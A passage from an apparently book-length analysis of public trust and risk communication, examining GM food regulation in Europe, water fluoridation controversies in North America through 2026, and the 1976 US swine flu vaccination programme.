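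Golden rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A, might have fulfilled part of the promise. In 2000 an American news magazine said on its cover that the rice could save a million children a year. The first version contained too little of the nutrient to do that, and better versions took years to develop. Hardly any farmers had received the rice by 2024, when a Philippine court halted its cultivation. Supporters blame regulation and campaigners for the delay, and they are partly right, but the rice was not ready when they first made the claim.

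Claims about the safety of GM food have held up much better. The US National Academies reviewed more than 900 studies in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence that the GM foods then on sale were riskier to health than their conventional counterparts. The European Commission had reached a similar view in 2010 after 25 years of EU-funded research. This consensus covers approved products, not every possible GM plant, and it doesn't settle the environmental questions. In British field trials reported in 2003, the weedkillers used with GM beet and oilseed rape left fewer weeds and insects for wildlife than conventional methods did.

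Some critics claimed to have found serious harm. In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini published a two-year study in which he reported that rats given a GM maize or the weedkiller Roundup developed more tumours and died sooner. He showed journalists the paper in advance on condition that they did not consult other scientists, and photographs of rats with huge tumours were published around the world.

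Séralini had divided 200 rats into 20 groups of ten, using a strain that often develops tumours in old age without any treatment. If seven in ten untreated rats get a tumour within two years, a control group of ten will have five or fewer rats with tumours about 15% of the time by chance. Each treated group would then have an 85% chance of looking worse than the controls, even if the treatment did nothing. With groups this small, one lucky control group could produce an alarming result across the whole study.

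The journal retracted the paper in 2013 because its results were inconclusive, though the editor found no fraud. Another journal reprinted it the next year. An EU-funded team later repeated the two-year test with groups of 50 rats of each sex and found no adverse effects. Kenya had already banned GM imports in November 2012, citing Séralini's study, and did not lift the ban until 2022, nine years after the retraction.

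### Did BSE cause the rejection of GM food?

Much of the European public rejected GM food even though nobody has shown that regulators were wrong to call the approved products safe to eat. If a broken expectation was responsible, it must have come from something other than GM food. The obvious candidate is BSE (mad cow disease), which may have left people distrustful of later assurances about food.

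If that explanation is right, countries that suffered badly from BSE should have turned against GM food more than countries that hardly had it. The EU's Eurobarometer surveys asked whether people agreed that GM food should be encouraged. The table gives the percentage who agreed, from a series that the social psychologist George Gaskell and colleagues compiled, beside each country's approximate total of BSE cases.

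| Country | BSE cases | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | over 180,000 | 52 | 37 | 46 | 35 | 44 |
| Ireland | 1,650 | 57 | 45 | 57 | 43 | 37 |
| Portugal | 1,100 | 63 | 47 | 53 | 56 | 37 |
| France | 1,000 | 43 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| Spain | 800 | 66 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 35 |
| Germany | 420 | 47 | 42 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| Austria | 8 | 22 | 26 | 33 | 24 | 23 |
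| Sweden | 1 | 35 | 33 | 41 | 24 | 28 |
| Greece | 1 | 49 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 10 |

In the first survey, in October and November 1996, seven months after Dorrell's announcement, about half the British still favoured GM food. Support was lowest in Austria, which had had no cases of BSE. Between 1996 and 1999, support fell most steeply in Greece, which also had no cases. Britain, Ireland and Portugal had far more BSE relative to their herds than most of Europe, and by 2010 they were the three countries in the table most favourable to GM food.

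A second wave of BSE came in late 2000 and early 2001, when Germany, Spain and Italy found their first infected home-bred cattle and beef sales collapsed across the continent. German ministers had been claiming that the country was free of the disease, and two of them resigned. Yet between 1999 and 2002, support for GM food rose by three points in Spain, stayed level in France, and fell by two points in Germany and seven in Italy. The pattern was not uniform, but a general collapse of trust should have reduced support more than this.

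The number of BSE cases in a country is an imperfect measure of its exposure to the scandal. Germans cut back on beef in 1996, although BSE had been found there only in a handful of imported animals, because they read the same news as the British. The comparison therefore does not rule out that BSE made all Europeans somewhat warier. But it is evidence against the idea that people turned against GM food because their own government had given them false assurances about BSE. Swedes and Danes were already sceptical of GM food in 1996, as were Austrians, more than a million of whom signed a petition against it the following year. These attitudes look like Mahoney's prior conditions.

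Around 2000, Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues ran 55 focus groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Participants often brought up BSE, but as a typical example of how governments and companies behave rather than as the event that changed their minds. The researchers listed the belief that BSE was to blame among policymakers' myths about the public. This evidence fits the survey figures, but it is not conclusive, because people may not know what changed their minds.

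BSE probably mattered more to decision-makers than to ordinary shoppers. Campaigners and journalists could cite it to explain briefly why an official assurance might be worthless. The Commission had just been censured for favouring the beef trade, so it was in a poor position to push GM approvals on reluctant governments. If so, distrust spread from beef to GM crops partly because institutions feared making the same mistake twice, and it could have spread without much change in shoppers' beliefs.

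### The American comparison

The United States settled its approach before there was much public argument. A 1986 federal framework made existing agencies responsible for regulating GM products, and in 1992 the Food and Drug Administration decided that most GM foods needed no special approval or label. GM crops were already widespread when the country found its first case of BSE in December 2003, and farmers kept planting them. More than 90% of American maize and soya is now GM. Canadian farmers also kept planting GM crops after BSE was found in a home-bred cow there in May 2003.

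In a Pew survey published in 2020, 38% of Americans called GM food unsafe to eat and 27% called it safe. Americans have been eating it for thirty years, but many did so without knowing, so their behaviour reveals little about whether they trust it. American regulation also had failures. In 2000 a GM maize approved only for animals turned up in taco shells, and companies recalled hundreds of products. The authorities found no proof that the maize had made anyone ill, and the affair had little lasting effect on what farmers grew.

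Congress did not pass a labelling law until 2016, and labelling became compulsory in 2022. Companies had long argued that a label would look like a warning. Vermont briefly had its own labelling law in 2016, and the economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared opinion there with the rest of the country before and after. Opposition to GM food fell by 19% in Vermont relative to elsewhere. One small state is limited evidence, but the result suggests that labels can reassure people by giving them control. British shoppers' behaviour with the tomato paste also suggests this. Once European supermarkets had promised to be free of GM ingredients, however, companies mostly used labels to identify which products to drop.

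### Other explanations

Europeans had little to gain from the first GM crops. In the same Eurobarometer surveys that recorded falling support for GM food, most people approved of using genetic engineering to make medicines. Distrust of scientists and regulators alone would have led people to reject both. In a later experiment in New Zealand and five European countries, researchers sold fruit at roadside stalls, labelled as organic, conventional, or GM and unsprayed. Many customers chose the fruit labelled GM, which was actually ordinary fruit, when it was the cheapest.

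European governments risked little by refusing genetically modified crops. Europe in the 1990s produced more food than it could sell, and the seeds came largely from companies in the United States, which was already fighting the EU over hormone-treated beef. Green parties entered several national governments between 1995 and 1999, including those of France and Germany. These conditions would have made approval difficult even without BSE. They also help to explain why Spain, where insect-resistant maize solved a real problem for farmers, kept growing it after France and Germany had stopped.

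### Did strict approval restore trust?

European governments adopted the 2004 rules on labels and independent assessment partly to win back public confidence, but support for GM food fell instead in most countries between 2002 and 2005, and again in many of them by 2010. Worry may have eased since. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, 27% of respondents chose GM ingredients when asked to pick their concerns from a list of food risks, whereas 66% had said in 2010 that they were worried about them. But the two questions were different, and people limited to a few choices will leave some worries out.

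There is reason to think that the EU's labelling and approval rules kept suspicion of GM crops going. Companies avoid the label, so shoppers don't get used to seeing it on food they like. Approval is expensive, so most applicants are large corporations, which supports the belief that GM crops serve corporate interests. For years, national governments also failed to reach the required majority for or against GM products that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had found safe, and the European Commission had to approve them alone. Citizens could reasonably conclude that the governments knew of risks EFSA had missed.

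In 2015 the EU gave up on a common policy for growing GM crops and let each country ban a crop without showing that it was dangerous. Most countries did. An Italian farmer who had planted MON 810, an insect-resistant maize and the only GM crop grown commercially in the EU, challenged his country's ban, but in February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld both the procedure and the ban.

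### The gene-editing law of 2026

Gene editing has strained this system. Breeders can now make small changes at a chosen point in a plant's DNA (targeted mutagenesis) or insert a gene from a plant it could have crossed with anyway (cisgenesis). The EU calls these methods new genomic techniques. Some of the resulting plants are indistinguishable from what conventional breeding could produce. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2001 law on genetically modified organisms covered plants made by new methods of mutagenesis. Europe's treatment of the new techniques thus depended on a law that legislators wrote during the moratorium, before the techniques existed. This fits the definition of path dependence more closely than anything in the opinion polls.

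Changing the law took eight years. The European Commission proposed new rules in 2023, and the European Parliament and the national governments adopted them on 17 June 2026. The rules entered into force on 16 July but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, gene-edited plants remain subject to the old GMO rules.

The law creates two categories. Category 1 covers plants whose changes are judged equivalent to conventional breeding. After an official check, they are treated as ordinary plants, with no GMO risk assessment. The Government of Slovenia's *Slovenia not in favour of the agreement on the proposal* (2025) explains that only their seeds and other planting material carry a label, so farmers and food companies can still avoid them, and that category 1 excludes plants designed to tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide. All other plants fall into category 2 and still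 need risk assessment, authorisation and labels.

The exclusions closely match the disputes of the 1990s. Monsanto's soya tolerated a weedkiller and its maize produced an insecticide. Gene-edited plants with either trait will have to go through the stricter procedure, however small the change to their DNA. Legislators eased the rules for other gene-edited plants by separating them from GM crops, but this did not reduce distrust of GM crops.

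According to the Council of the European Union's *Draft minutes* (2026), Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against the law in April, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. That left 18 governments in favour, a majority rarely reached for any GM product. Several opponents attached statements. Austria wrote that dropping the risk assessment violated the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of full certainty does not excuse ignoring a possible danger. It also asked how organic farmers could keep out unlabelled category 1 products without huge extra costs. Hungary objected that the law sorts plants by the number and type of changes to their DNA rather than by their new traits. This objection is serious because a single small change can matter more than many harmless ones. The usual reply is that the same is true of conventional breeding, which requires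 no such tests.

Slovakia has sued the EU over the regulation. Its prime minister, Robert Fico, complained in September that the regulation "essentially said that 'everything is fine'" and that there was no evidence for this, as quoted in TASR's *PM Fico*. SAFE (2026), an advocacy group that supports the case, says the legal argument returns to the 2018 ruling that gene-edited plants are GMOs and must follow the same rules. The 2018 judges were interpreting a law that the legislature has now changed, so Slovakia will need more than that precedent. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, reports in *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* that a German organic breeding association has brought a separate case. Neither lawsuit suspends the regulation by itself.

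England, freed from EU rules by Brexit, moved faster and has also faced a court challenge. Case (2026) reported in *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing* that a judge had ruled against ministers in a case that could force changes to the English system, and that a hearing on the remedy was due in November.

The European Parliament's announcement of the vote, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), resembles earlier promotion of genetically modified crops. It describes the new plants as resisting pests and a changing climate, yielding more and needing less pesticide. Some may do so, but few are on sale anywhere. The 1998 advertisements about hunger did not help the industry when shoppers looked for the benefits and found cheaper weed control instead.

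Leaving the label off food is the larger gamble. The practical reasons for doing so are that laboratories often cannot tell an edited plant from a conventional one, so inspectors would have to rely on paperwork, and that labels would probably lead supermarkets to exclude the products, as they did in 1999. But shoppers who learn in 2029 that they have been eating gene-edited food for a year will hear the same argument Monsanto made about soya in 1996, that the food is equivalent to the ordinary kind and needed no label.

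## Water fluoridation in the United States and Canada

Since 1945, towns in the United States and Canada have added fluoride to tap water to prevent tooth decay. Residents who object can do little to avoid it except buy bottled water or a special filter. For decades, American health officials told the public that fluoridation carried no danger at all. Although voters often rejected it, fluoridation spread to more than 200 million Americans. Utah and Florida banned it in 2025.

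### What fluoride does, and at what dose

Bacteria in the mouth turn sugar into acid, which dissolves minerals out of tooth enamel. Fluoride helps the minerals return and makes enamel more resistant to acid. Early researchers thought children had to swallow fluoride while their teeth were forming. Dentists now believe most of the benefit comes from contact with teeth already in the mouth, so toothpaste can supply much of it.

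Too much fluoride in early childhood causes fluorosis, which ranges from faint white streaks on the enamel to brown stains and pits. Very high doses over many years also damage bones. The levels that matter in the dispute are close together:

| Fluoride, milligrams per litre of water | Significance |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Level recommended in the United States since 2015 |
| 0.7 to 1.2 | Earlier recommended range, with more for colder places, where people drink less water |
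| 1.5 | World Health Organization guideline limit; a 2024 federal review linked exposure above this level to lower IQ in children |
| 4.0 | Legal maximum in American drinking water |

### An endorsement in mid-trial

In the 1930s and early 1940s, H. Trendley Dean, a dentist at the US Public Health Service, compared towns whose water naturally contained different amounts of fluoride. Children in towns with about 1 milligram per litre had far fewer cavities than children in towns with little fluoride, and hardly any visible tooth staining. Grand Rapids, Michigan, began adding fluoride to its water in January 1945, with nearby Muskegon as an unfluoridated control. According to EBSCO, researchers planned to run this and similar trials for ten to fifteen years. Tooth decay fell substantially within a few years, and supporters saw no need to wait for the trials to finish. Two Wisconsin dentists,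 John Frisch and Francis Bull, were already lobbying hard for other towns to start fluoridating.

The Public Health Service endorsed fluoridation in 1950, when the oldest children born in Grand Rapids since the trial began were five. Permanent teeth start to come through at about six, so the trial could not yet show how fluoridation from birth affected them, let alone whether it had slow effects on the rest of the body. The trial lost its control city in 1951, when Muskegon began fluoridating its own water.

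Officials knew they were cutting the research short. In June 1951, at a meeting transcribed in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Fourth Annual Conference of State Dental Directors with the Public Health Service* (1951), Katherine Bain of the federal Children's Bureau recalled a parallel trial in Newburgh, New York. Its technical committee had hoped to keep the study quiet for ten years and then give a definitive answer, including on any harmful effects. But the early results attracted so much interest that officials felt they had to go ahead.

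Early advocates of fluoridation were right that it reduced tooth decay. After fifteen years, children born in Grand Rapids since fluoridation began there in 1945 had less than half as much decay as children there had had before. Dean's surveys also gave advocates some reason to think fluoridation was safe, because many people had drunk naturally fluoridated water all their lives without obvious illness. That evidence could rule out a common, conspicuous disease but not a small effect that nobody had looked for.

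### "Lay off it altogether"

Bull, who ran dental education for Wisconsin's health board, was the main speaker at the 1951 conference. The chairman, John Knutson of the Public Health Service, said they would like to see 16,000 community water supplies fluoridated that year, and he asked Bull to explain how to persuade the towns.

Bull said that every earlier public health programme had done some harm, and that immunisation had recently made so many Wisconsin children sick that two county nurses "nearly went crazy". But he said fluoridation had "absolutely no bad connected with it". He advised the directors not to raise the question of toxicity ("Lay off it altogether") and suggested telling people, "We know there is absolutely no effect other than reducing tooth decay." Yet he had just acknowledged that some fluorosis occurred at 1.2 parts per million (1.2 mg/L), the level Wisconsin recommended,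 so he knew this assurance was false, at least about stained teeth.

Much of Bull's advice was about wording. He told promoters not to mention sodium fluoride, one of the chemicals in use, because people knew it as rat poison. They should say "controlled" rather than "artificial" fluoridation and never call it experimental. They should also survey children's teeth before a town started, so that they could later show taxpayers what their money had bought, but they should not present the survey as a test of whether fluoridation worked. "We have told the public it works, so we can't go back on that," Bull said. He was treating the earlier assurance as self-binding, though the benefit it promised turned out to be real.

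Bull thought the profession's earlier caution was a bigger problem than its present certainty. Opponents could quote dental school deans and the Public Health Service itself, which had called fluoridation experimental only a year before. He complained of having to live down "past history a lot of us helped create". Surgeon General Leonard Scheele told the same meeting about a commissioner in Washington, D.C., who had opposed fluoridation because of that earlier advice, then announced that new evidence had changed his mind. Scheele said the commissioner had done this "without embarrassment", which suggests the earlier caution was less of a problem than Bull thought.

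Bull spoke for Wisconsin, and the transcript does not show how many states followed his advice. But Knutson called his talk "masterful", and none of the directors who spoke in the discussion afterwards objected to his advice on toxicity. They argued about whether publishing a rebuttal to a rumour about cancer in mice would spread the rumour. Bull preferred to answer it by publicising the low cancer rates in places with natural fluoride. That comparison was nearly worthless as evidence of safety, because those places also differed from others in their residents' age, wealth and much else.

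### Conspiracy theories and real doubts

Some opponents said that fluoridation was a communist plot to weaken Americans. Others blamed it for almost every known disease, or called it forced medication. In 1975 John Yiamouyiannis and Dean Burk, two scientists who campaigned against fluoridation, claimed that it caused thousands of cancer deaths a year. They had compared fluoridated and unfluoridated cities, but the difference in cancer deaths disappeared when other researchers adjusted properly for age, sex and race.

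Some doubts about fluoridation deserved an answer. In *Fluoridation of Public Drinking Water* (1952), a U.S. House committee advised towns to be cautious because questions about long-term safety were still open. George Waldbott, a Michigan allergist, published reports of patients who seemed to fall ill from fluoridated water and recover when they stopped drinking it. Such case reports are weak evidence, and controlled studies never established the illness he described, but it would have been reasonable to investigate them.

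Promoters often treated both kinds of opponent the same way. In the 1960s the American Dental Association published a dossier on opponents that listed Waldbott and other scientists alongside the Ku Klux Klan. In *Scientific Knowledge in Controversy* (1991), the sociologist Brian Martin described how leading supporters attacked critics' reputations and how the profession discouraged dentists from speaking against fluoridation. Martin was sympathetic to dissenters, and some of those he discussed made wild claims. Still, a young researcher who saw what happened to Waldbott would have had good reason to avoid the subject, and people could then mistake a lack of studies for evidence of safety.

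### Why voters kept saying no

Bull urged the dental directors to keep fluoridation off the ballot. "If we get public health by referendum, God help us," he said. He had already seen a city of 18,000 people vote it out as toxic after six or eight months. Voters rejected fluoridation in about three out of five of the several hundred local referendums held in the 1950s and 1960s.

Many social scientists at the time thought that people voted against fluoridation because they felt powerless and resented those in charge. Robert Crain, Elihu Katz and Donald Rosenthal disputed this in *The Politics of Community Conflict* (1969), which compared decisions in hundreds of American cities. They found that how a city made decisions mattered more than how alienated its residents were. Cities were more likely to adopt fluoridation where a mayor supported it publicly and a strong executive could settle the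 matter, and less likely where the public took a larger part in the decision. Once a campaign started, voters heard experts contradict each other about a possible poison, and many who were not hostile to dentists or officials sensibly preferred to leave the water as it was.

Martin objected that in most research on the subject, scholars took the benefits of fluoridation for granted and then asked what was wrong with its opponents. He thought the science alone did not settle the dispute, because people also disagreed about whether a community may treat individuals without their consent. He noticed that partisans who thought the benefit large also tended to think the risk negligible and the ethics simple, while their opponents took the reverse view on all three.

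Both accounts make it unlikely that resistance began with a broken expectation. Voters started rejecting fluoridation within months of the federal endorsement, before any later finding could have contradicted the promise of safety. These defeats did relatively little to stop fluoridation, because most places decided through councils or health boards, as Bull had advised. By the 2010s about seven in ten Americans on public water systems had fluoridated water. Most of them had never voted on it, so its spread is poor evidence that they had accepted it.

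### The benefit shrinks and the doubts grow

In 2006 the National Research Council, which advises the American government, reviewed the legal maximum for fluoride in drinking water, 4 milligrams per litre, and concluded that it should be lowered because it did not protect children from severe fluorosis. The council also found that Chinese studies linking fluoride to lower IQ were consistent enough to justify further research. Its review did not assess fluoridation, which uses much lower levels. Twenty years later the maximum is still 4. The reason may not be that officials felt bound by earlier assurances, since only about 200,000 Americans were drinking water with that much natural fluoride. In 2015 the government did lower its recommended level for fluoridation, to 0.7 milligrams per litre, because people were also getting fluoride from toothpaste and other sources, and fluorosis had become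 more common.

The benefit has since shrunk. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found in 2015 that fluoridation reduced decay in children's baby teeth by about a third, but most of the studies dated from before 1975, when fluoride toothpaste became common. A 2024 update put the modern benefit at about a quarter of a tooth per child, though the estimate was so uncertain that the benefit could be zero. If a quarter is right, fluoridation in a city with 10,000 children would prevent decay in about 2,500 baby teeth. That might still be worth the small cost, but it is far less than the two thirds of all decay that Bull promised to prevent.

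The National Toxicology Program, a US federal research body, concluded with moderate confidence in an August 2024 review that fluoride exposure above 1.5 milligrams per litre is associated with lower IQ in children. The evidence came mainly from countries such as China, India and Mexico, and the programme said there was too little to tell whether 0.7 milligrams per litre has any effect. A related analysis of 74 studies in *JAMA Pediatrics* (2025), led by Kyla Taylor, found no clear relationship between fluoride and IQ in studies where the water contained less than 1.5 milligrams per litre.

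Individual studies at lower doses have had conflicting results. Rivka Green and colleagues (2019) followed 512 mothers and children in six Canadian cities, some of them fluoridated. An extra milligram per litre of fluoride in a pregnant woman's urine was associated with an IQ 4.5 points lower in boys but not in girls, a difference that is hard to explain. A study that followed about 1,000 people from birth in Dunedin, New Zealand, found no difference in IQ between those who had grown up with fluoridated water and those who had not. Linuz Aggeborn and Mattias Öhman (2021) used natural variation in the fluoride content of Swedish groundwater and found no effect on scores in military entrance tests. In the United States, Rob Warren and colleagues (2025) found that teenagers who had lived with recommended levels did slightly better on school tests than those who had not. Warren's team had to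 infer exposure from where people went to school, but their study and the Swedish one make a large effect at 0.7 milligrams per litre unlikely.

The older assurances look worse, because Wisconsin was recommending 1.2 milligrams per litre when Bull told his colleagues to say there was no effect except on decay. That is only a fifth below the level that now worries federal reviewers. The American Dental Association said in ADA News in 2025 that "eighty years of community water fluoridation at optimal levels has proven safe", but the level considered optimal changed in that time, partly because the old one was staining children's teeth.

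Health officials stopped a planned release of the toxicology report in May 2022, and emails disclosed through a lawsuit showed that government supporters of fluoridation had objected to it. There was a legitimate reason for delay, because the National Academies had twice criticised earlier drafts for failing to justify their conclusions. But the emails gave opponents documentary evidence, which they had rarely had before, that officials had held back unwelcome science.

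### The lawsuit

That evidence emerged in a case that began in 2016, when Food & Water Watch and other groups asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to ban fluoridation under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The agency refused, and they sued. In September 2024 Judge Edward Chen ruled that fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams per litre posed an "unreasonable risk" to children's IQ, and ordered the EPA to act. He based the ruling on safety margins. Regulators usually want a harmful dose to be at least ten times the dose people receive, and 1.5 milligrams per litre is only about twice 0.7. He did not find that 0.7 had been shown to lower IQ.

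The Biden administration appealed Chen's ruling three days before it left office, and the Trump administration continued the appeal on legal grounds (Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, 2026, *Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case*). On 21 May 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the ruling because of how Chen had run the case (*Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, 2026). After the first trial, both sides had wanted a decision on the evidence they had presented. Chen instead waited for the toxicology report, which they had agreed not to use, and held a second trial. The appeals judges told him to decide the case again using only the evidence from the first trial.

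Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* notes that the judges did not decide whether fluoride at 0.7 milligrams per liter is dangerous. The plaintiffs asked the judges to clarify what evidence Judge Chen could consider about the plaintiffs' right to sue, according to Connett and Reeves's *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). The U.S. Supreme Court's docket in *Food & Water Watch v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) shows that the plaintiffs had until 18 October to seek a further appeal.

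### Utah, Florida and the states that refused

The ruling had already helped opponents of fluoridation before it was overturned. MultiState notes that the first statewide bans came after the ruling. It also cites the Fluoride Action Network, one of the plaintiffs, which counted 62 communities that ended, suspended or prevented fluoridation between September 2024 and April 2025. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had long campaigned against fluoride, became health secretary in February 2025.

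Utah's ban, which took effect that May, removed the decision from local voters. Bloomberg Law's *Utah Becomes First State to Ban Community Water Fluoridation* reports that about half the state's population had fluoridated water in 2020. The sponsor, Stephanie Gricius, had told a constituent two years earlier that a ban "will never pass", according to The Blaze. WUSF (2025) reported that she accepted that fluoride can have some benefits but thought the government should not give it to people without their informed consent. She did not base her case on fluoride being poisonous. Governor Spencer Cox said it was "not a bill I care that much about" when he agreed to sign it (Fortune, 2025). Florida's House then passed a ban by 88 votes to 27 (KSL's *Florida joins Utah in banning fluoride in public water*), and Governor Ron DeSantis signed it in May.

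AP's *Utah bans fluoride in public drinking water, a first in the US* lists New Hampshire, North Dakota and Tennessee, all with Republican legislatures, as having rejected similar measures by March 2025. More bills followed in 2026, as CareQuest Institute (2026), which supports fluoridation, had expected. But on 1 December 2026 Terrell (2026), in *Bills to Remove Fluoride From Water Getting Watered Down*, complained that dental and public health groups had weakened or killed such legislation. Her article appeared in the magazine of the John Birch Society, the anti-communist group that helped make fluoridation notorious in the 1960s, so she had no motive to play down the success of fluoridation's opponents.

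Local councils still vote on fluoridation. In September 2026 the council of Two Rivers, Wisconsin, voted 7–2 to stop adding fluoride to the city's drinking water. In 1951 Bull had told his colleagues that Wisconsin's promoters of fluoridation were bypassing Manitowoc, a few miles from Two Rivers, because of organised opposition there, and he complained of newspaper advertisements headed "Poison". Charniak (2026), in *Two Rivers City Council votes 7-2 to end fluoride in city drinking water*, reports a different argument in Two Rivers, where members in the majority thought the city should not force fluoride on residents.

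### Calgary changes its mind

Calgary's voters rejected fluoridation four times between 1957 and 1971, then approved it in 1989, and the city began fluoridating its water in 1991. The council ended the program in 2011 without holding a referendum. The equipment needed an expensive upgrade, and some council members objected to medicating people through the water supply.

Lindsay McLaren and colleagues at the University of Calgary compared Calgary with Edmonton, which had kept its fluoride. In 2018 and 2019, about 65% of seven-year-olds in Calgary had experienced decay in their baby teeth, compared with 55% in Edmonton. A comparison of two cities can't exclude every other cause, but surveys before 2011 had not shown such a gap. In October 2021, 62% of Calgary's voters chose to restore fluoridation. After delays over cost and equipment, the city resumed it on 30 June 2025, the day before Florida's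 ban took effect.

Calgary reversed its rejection of fluoridation in the 1980s and again in 2021. San Antonio, Texas, voted no in 1966 and 1985 and yes in 2000. Early hostility to fluoridation does not seem to reinforce itself as path dependence requires, at least where a town can vote again. Unlike most towns, Calgary also had a recent local measurement of the harm from stopping fluoridation.

### Old assurances or new politics?

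Calgary's voters restored fluoridation during a severe wave of COVID-19 infections, in one of Canada's most conservative provinces. Their vote also makes it harder to attribute the recent American reversal to distrust of health agencies after the pandemic. That distrust probably helped Kennedy reach office and made American legislators more willing to defy medical associations, but it does not always turn people against fluoride.

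Decades of dismissal cannot explain the timing either. People in Utah had heard the same assurances for generations, as had people in Tennessee, where the ban failed. The change came between August 2024 and February 2025, when a federal review, a federal judge and then a health secretary all gave authority to a complaint that officials had treated as a delusion. Party politics explains more of what followed, since both bans came from Republican states with a sympathetic administration in Washington, but not all of it, because other Republican legislatures refused to pass bans.

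Dismissal probably also made the reversal easier indirectly. Health agencies had treated toxicity as a subject for cranks for so long that they had little American research on children's IQ when the question became serious. The National Research Council was still calling for such research in 2006, 61 years after fluoridation began in Grand Rapids. An agency that had studied the question in the 1980s might have been able to tell legislators whether 0.7 milligrams per litre affects children's IQ. It would also have lost less credibility by admitting that 1.5 milligrams per litre may be harmful if it had never promised "absolutely no effect".

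But Gricius and the council in Two Rivers were disputing the legitimacy of the decision, so better evidence of safety would not have answered their objection. That objection is as old as fluoridation, and a smaller dental benefit makes it harder to override.

Federal policy remained unsettled in late 2026. Kennedy had said in 2025 that he would tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to stop recommending fluoridation, but Charniak was still reporting the CDC's guideline of 0.7 milligrams per liter in September 2026. The EPA is reassessing fluoride's toxicity. Its announcement of the review protocol, reproduced in Water Online's *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride*, presents the review as part of the administration's commitment to "Make America Healthy Again". Kennedy announced his conclusion long before the review began. If the EPA agrees with him, dentists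 will have reason to suspect that politics influenced the result, much as opponents of fluoridation suspected the officials who held back the toxicology report in 2022.

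## Influenza alarms of 1976 and 2009

The officials who promoted nuclear power, British beef and fluoridation mostly dismissed risks, whereas health officials facing influenza seemed to overstate them. In 1976 the United States tried to vaccinate its whole population against a pandemic that never came. In 2009 governments bought hundreds of millions of doses against a pandemic that killed far fewer people than they had feared. Each vaccine also turned out to cause a rare, serious illness, so any distrust that followed could have come from the false alarm, the failed assurance that the vaccine was safe, or both.

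### Fort Dix

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp of 19,000 people in New Jersey, began falling ill. One refused a hospital bed, went on an overnight hike and died. In February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in him and three other soldiers, and blood tests later suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught it. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) explains that the virus alarmed experts because it resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. That pandemic had killed about half a million Americans. Few people under 50 were likely to have any immunity to such a virus. Many specialists also expected a new pandemic about every ten years, based on only a handful of past ones.

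By March investigators had found no spread outside the camp, and even inside it an ordinary flu strain had become dominant.

### From 2% to certainty

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) uses interviews and official files to trace how officials described the danger in stronger terms as word of it moved up through the government. On 10 March 1976 the CDC's outside advisers agreed that manufacturers should make a vaccine. Most of them later said they had privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2% to 20%, but nobody argued over figures at the meeting. Three days later David Sencer, the CDC's director, finished a memo describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, who had just met Sencer, wrote to the president's budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

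Mathews had merged two separate questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. As Neustadt and Fineberg point out, an adviser who gave each a 2% chance should have thought the combination very unlikely (1 in 2,500).

Sencer's part in this is disputed. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer and Millar, who ran the programme, recalled that the CDC had deliberately underemphasised the 1918 pandemic. But the second fact listed in Sencer's memo was that a related virus had killed 450,000 Americans in that pandemic.

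Senior health officials refused to give President Gerald Ford a probability, because they thought it unscientific to put a number on a guess. This made it hard to change course later. An estimate of 10% in March might have fallen to 1% by August, but officials had only called the danger "possible", which was still true in August.

On 24 March 1976 Ford asked a group of scientists for a show of hands on mass vaccination, and all of them raised their hands. Two weeks earlier Russell Alexander, a CDC adviser, had asked what evidence would justify storing the vaccine instead of using it. He got no answer, and nobody invited him to the White House. Ford then told the public that there was "a very real possibility" of an epidemic, but that no one knew how serious it could be. The risk was therefore oversold more inside the government than to the public.

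### Forty million injections

Congress provided $135 million. The manufacturers would not release the vaccine without protection from lawsuits, so in August Congress made the government liable for claims. Sencer and Millar believe that this dispute led people to suspect something was wrong with the vaccine.

Vaccinations began on 1 October. On 11 October three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after being vaccinated at the same clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. The CDC then pointed out that ten to twelve of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 die on any given day. If a million people of that age were vaccinated, at least 100 would die within a day by coincidence. Officials had expected such deaths but had not warned the public, partly because they thought a warning would discourage people from getting vaccinated. The scare seems to have had little effect on vaccination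 in Pittsburgh, where nearly 43% of adults were vaccinated, compared with only 23% in Philadelphia.

In November a Minnesota doctor reported that a vaccinated patient had Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and occasionally death. More reports followed, and on 16 December the government suspended the programme. More than 40 million people had been vaccinated. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, vaccination made the syndrome about eleven times as likely, but the risk was still only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying from it 1 in 2 million. At those rates, about 380 of 40 million vaccinated people would develop the syndrome, all but about 35 of them because of the vaccine, and 20 would die from it. A later estimate in *Vaccine Hesitancy* is almost the same, at one extra case per 100,000 people.

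Few people would have objected to that risk in a pandemic. But since the Fort Dix outbreak, the country had recorded only one case of swine flu that investigators could not trace directly to pigs.

### What probability would have justified the 1976 programme?

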